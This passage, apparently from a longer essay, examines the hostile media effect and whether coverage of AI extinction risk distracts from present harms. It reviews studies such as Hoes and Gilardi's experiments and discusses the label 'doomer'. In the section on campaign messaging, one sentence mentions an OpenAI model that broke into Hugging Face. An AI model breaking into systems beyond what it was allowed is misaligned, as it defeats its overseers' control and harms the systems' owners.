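Part of the explanation is that people compare coverage with what they believe to be true. Someone who is sure that one side is guilty will find a balanced report unfair, even if she describes its contents accurately. For the same reason, a safety advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and a sceptic who puts it near zero could both object to an article that gave them equal space. But the students also disagreed about the contents, and the two sides counted different numbers of favourable references. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for that disagreement, the two sides still differed about fairness, so both explanations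 seem to be needed.

The effect doesn't appear every time. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed particular articles to supporters of Carter and Reagan and found no general tendency to see the articles as hostile. Few of these people had strong feelings about either man, and the election was over. People who think that AI may kill everyone, or that a cult is misleading the public about AI, are more like the students who watched the Beirut tape.

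### How large the effect is

Hansen and Kim combined 34 studies in 2011 and found an average effect of *r* = 0.296, which is usually called moderate. *The Hostile Media Effect*, Krismer's 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, criticises their statistics and choice of studies. Some of the 34 were surveys that asked people about news coverage in general. If respondents had different articles in mind, nobody can tell whether those articles were neutral.

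Krismer kept only experiments that showed both sides the same material, which left 46 results from 23 studies. The average gap between the two sides was 0.67 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average pro-Arab viewer would rate a programme as more pro-Israeli than about 75% of pro-Israeli viewers would. The difference is clear, but many people don't fit the pattern. Hansen and Kim's figure converts to a gap of about 0.62, so the disagreement over methods hardly changes the estimated effect.

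Hansen and Kim found that the hostile media effect was stronger among people who were more involved with the issue. Krismer found no significant influence of involvement, but with 23 studies, the analysis could easily have missed a real one. *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* includes a recent review of the research, which supports Hansen and Kim's finding and adds that people see more hostility when they identify strongly with a group. Rationalists share friends, parties and founding texts, so one would expect the effect to be strong among them.

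The outlet's name can also affect whether readers see bias. In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022) ran two online experiments, each with just over 800 Americans, on news about the police and about Covid rules. Partisans saw bias in neutral reports from outlets associated with the other side, even after the researchers controlled for participants' existing views of the outlet and the news. A rationalist who still resents The New York Times's 2021 article about Slate Star Codex may therefore read a sentence in that paper as a sneer and pass over the same sentence in The New Yorker. This is a guess, because the experiments were about political parties, and nobody seems to have shown the same article about AI risk to safety advocates and their critics.

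Such an experiment would not need a neutral article. Psychologists also describe a *relative* hostile media effect, in which both sides agree which way a report leans, but each finds it less favourable to its own side than the other side does. Marche's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was clearly hostile, but a safety advocate and a sceptic might still disagree about how hostile it was, and the sceptic might even complain that Marche was too lenient.

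People with strong opinions do not treat all mixed evidence as hostile. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies with conflicting results, and each group came away more convinced. Safety advocates and their critics have similarly each quoted the surveys of AI researchers that they like. Krismer describes a proposal that partisans read news reports with more suspicion than scientific studies because a news report may sway the public, whereas a study reaches few people. The idea is sensible, but the size of a text's potential audience made no significant difference in Krismer's own analysis.

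### What follows for complaints about AI coverage

The hostile media effect predicts roughly what happened in September 2026, when Coxon's supporters objected to the word "doomer" while critics such as Bode accused the same press of accepting Coxon's story uncritically. The effect applies to Bode as much as to Coxon, because a critic who is certain that extinction is nonsense will think an article is credulous when it only reports the fear, and a safety advocate will think one is contemptuous when it quotes a sceptic.

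Anger from both sides doesn't show that coverage is about right, though editors like to say it does. In the Beirut ratings, the two sides were 3.8 points apart. If loyalty moves each side's rating by 1.9 points, coverage that deserved a 4, meaning it was slightly unfair to Israel, would get 2.1 from one side and 5.9 from the other, and both would complain. The coverage would have to deserve less than 3.1 or more than 6.9 for only one side to complain, so it could be quite biased and still anger both.

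The hostile media effect cannot show that a particular complaint is false. Vallone and colleagues say that the media are presumably "sometimes guilty as charged". They had no independent measure of whether the Beirut coverage was fair, and they left that question to content analysis. The views of their neutral students don't settle it, because those who knew little about the conflict agreed more with the pro-Israeli side, while those who knew more came out about halfway between the two sides.

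The students who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their own side. The correlation between knowledge and perceived hostility was 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab ones. Well-informed viewers may be more easily offended, but they also have more chances to notice what a report leaves out. Scott Aaronson could list what Metz's article omitted because he had spent hours telling Metz about it. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, since the knowledgeable students also cared more. But knowledge predicted perceived bias better than emotional involvement did.

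So the effect is a good reason to discount general impressions. If someone would say "the media always sneer at us" or "the media always fall for the hype" about almost any coverage, listeners learn little from hearing it. But the effect doesn't undermine Steven Adler's complaint about Marche's review. Adler gave page numbers for the definitions that Marche said were missing, so readers can check them regardless of how Adler feels about the Times.

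The students all rated the same tape on the same scale, so they couldn't all be right. Hashim and Weiss-Blatt could both be right, because he objects to how journalists treat the risk and she objects to how often they mention it.

### Do other scientists complain as much?

Most scientists who deal with journalists seem to have good experiences with them. In 2008 *Science* published Peters and colleagues' survey of epidemiologists and stem cell researchers. According to CORDIS's *Scientists' contacts with media mostly positive, survey reveals*, it covered 1,354 people in France, Germany, the UK, Japan and the US, almost two-thirds of whom had given at least one interview in the previous three years. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where one of the survey team worked, reported that 57% found their latest media appearance mostly positive and only 6% were unhappy with the result. It contrasted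 these figures with the horror stories scientists like to tell each other.

Bad stories about journalists can be common in a profession even if few of its members are unhappy with their own interviews. If 6% of 1,000 interviewed scientists were unhappy, there would be 60 bad stories, more than enough to spread through the profession. Vallone and colleagues made the same point about partisans, noting that those who are content with the coverage rarely write in to say so.

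The 6% is not a safe estimate for AI. In *Scientists see bright side of working with media* (2008), the researchers warn that surveys might give different results in more socially controversial fields, such as climate science and evolutionary biology. Stem cell research was also controversial in 2008, but few reporters called stem cell researchers a doomsday cult.

Ivanova, Schäfer and colleagues (2013), in *Is There a Medialization of Climate Science?*, surveyed 1,130 climate researchers in Germany in the winter of 2010 to 2011. About 62% had dealt with a news outlet in the past year, usually because a journalist or their own press office had asked. Those with better experiences of journalists had slightly more contact with them. Good experiences may encourage people to talk, or people who talk more may get better at it. If the first explanation is right, a survey of scientists who give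 interviews will overstate how content scientists are, because those who had a bad time have stopped answering the phone. The same problem would arise among rationalists who follow the advice not to talk to journalists. (Ivanova and colleagues also note that climate scientists and the press were on better terms in Germany than in the United States.)

People who agree that a danger is real can still disagree about how the media should cover it. In a Canadian survey of climate scientists, journalists and the public, most of the scientists and journalists wanted the media to cover climate change as a crisis (University of Victoria, 2021). But *Hey Media, Let Us Talk! Climate Scientists Tell New Survey* (Hyslop, 2021) reports that the three groups differed on how to explain the science to the public.

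Climate scientists are also the best example of committed experts with good grounds for a complaint. They objected to "balance" that gave people who deny human-made warming as much airtime as those who study it. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* calls this a drastic misinterpretation of the consensus, since 97% of scientists publishing on the subject point to human causes. *Climate Contrarians Overrepresented in Media Coverage, New Survey Finds*, from Inside Climate News, reports on a survey of nearly 1,900 scientists, in which 90% of those with more than ten peer-reviewed papers agreed with the consensus. The survey also suggested that the media were seeking out the contrarian minority. Climate scientists are presumably as prone to the hostile media effect as everyone else, but they were right about the coverage, and they could show it because someone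 had measured expert opinion and could compare the two.

Safety advocates can't make the same complaint, because AI researchers are much more divided about extinction risk than climate scientists are about warming. A reporter who quotes a sceptic next to a safety researcher is describing a real division. No survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers how satisfied they are with their press coverage, so nobody knows whether the dissatisfied ones are 6% of the field or most of it.

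### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

The students in the Beirut study also guessed how coverage would affect other people, and their guesses were 31 points apart. The claim that talk of AI doomsday distracts from present risks is also a guess about how coverage affects other people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this claim and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

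In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

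Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The researchers realised that "capable" combined an outcome's likelihood with the size of its impact, so in the second study they asked about likelihood (within ten years) and impact instead. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

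The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of how capable AI is of causing such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
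| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six changes is a fall. That drop of 0.42 is weaker evidence for distraction than it would be alone, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold, and in the larger third study it disappeared. The increase in capability in the first study still passed the threshold after the correction, so reading about extinction may even have made people take present harms a little more seriously.

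A failure to find an effect is informative only if the study could have found one. Based on the third study's published figures, the true change in perceived impact is probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale. Even a fall of 0.2 would be a very mild distraction. Someone who trusts the second and third studies equally could average them and get a fall of about 0.15, which would also be very mild.

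Participants in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, although one would expect human extinction to matter more than biased software. The ratings are a rough measure, perhaps because participants gave high numbers to anything that sounded bad or didn't take the extinction statements literally.

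### Readers, editors and legislators

The bluntness matters because attention is limited. A participant can give every danger a 9, but an editor has only one front page and a legislature can hold only so many hearings. Asking people to rank dangers would test this more directly, since putting one higher means putting another lower. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, along with support for petitions and AI policies, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

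Their comparison with a control group that read nothing also leaves out part of what the critics fear. If an editor runs a story about extinction in place of one about biased software, readers lose the second story, and this comparison doesn't measure the effect of that loss. The group that read about immediate harms is a better stand-in for the readers of the story that didn't run. The participants also read just five headlines on one day in 2024, a small fraction of what people read about Coxon in September 2026, and the researchers did not follow participants over the months in which a real distraction might build up.

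In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was not "automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, went further and said that claims of distraction should generally be assumed false. The experiments don't support such a broad claim. They show that worries accumulate in readers' minds rather than displace each other, at least for a few minutes, but institutions may behave differently.

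*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, says that the result weighs against the simple idea that individuals are being distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That reading is about right. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. An agenda could do that without changing any reader's mind, if the people who set it invite different experts and fund different research.

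Researchers can't randomly assign governments to worry about extinction, so evidence about institutions will probably stay weaker. Swoboda and colleagues offer a little. They note that OpenAI's restrictive agreements with departing staff limited discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be unexpected if the company were using one kind to hide another. Coxon's resignation may allow a better test because it was sudden. Researchers could count articles and bills about deepfakes, bias and lost jobs in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026. They would have to account for other events that month, including the calls for a slowdown from Altman, Amodei and Musk.

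Campaigners have their own reasons to avoid the trade-off. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in the summer of 2026. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends a story that starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and ends with catastrophe.

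Both pieces of work come from people whose work is persuasion, and focus groups are too small to show what the public thinks. But the advice conflicts with the distraction claim, because a campaigner who followed it would talk more about present harms to make the later warning easier to believe.

### The word "doomer"

Safety advocates complain about dismissive labels at least as much as about arguments. Hoes used one herself when she announced her results on X, writing that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post called the phrase "beyond obnoxious", but added that any bias she had would be against the side her finding helped. That makes the finding more credible, and it shows that a person can use a dismissive label and still study the question carefully.

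No published experiment seems to have tested whether labelling someone a "doomer" rather than a "safety researcher" changes what readers think, or whether a headline that calls the danger science fiction does. The message tests vary which harm people read about, and Hoes and Gilardi deliberately removed differences in tone when they rewrote their material.

Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), mentions this kind of name-calling, but its experiment tested arguments. Field randomly gave each expert one of four readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a Wired article about AI that did not discuss extinction. With 111 experts split among four readings, the experiment could have detected only large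 differences.

A proper test of labels would be cheap. Researchers could take one accurate article about someone like Coxon and change only what the headline calls him. They could then ask readers how likely they think a catastrophe is and, more usefully, whether they can say why he expects one. About 300 readers per version would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the one extinction headlines had on a five-point scale. "Doomer" might lead readers to dismiss the argument before they reach it, as safety advocates assume, or it might lead more of them to click on the article and read it.
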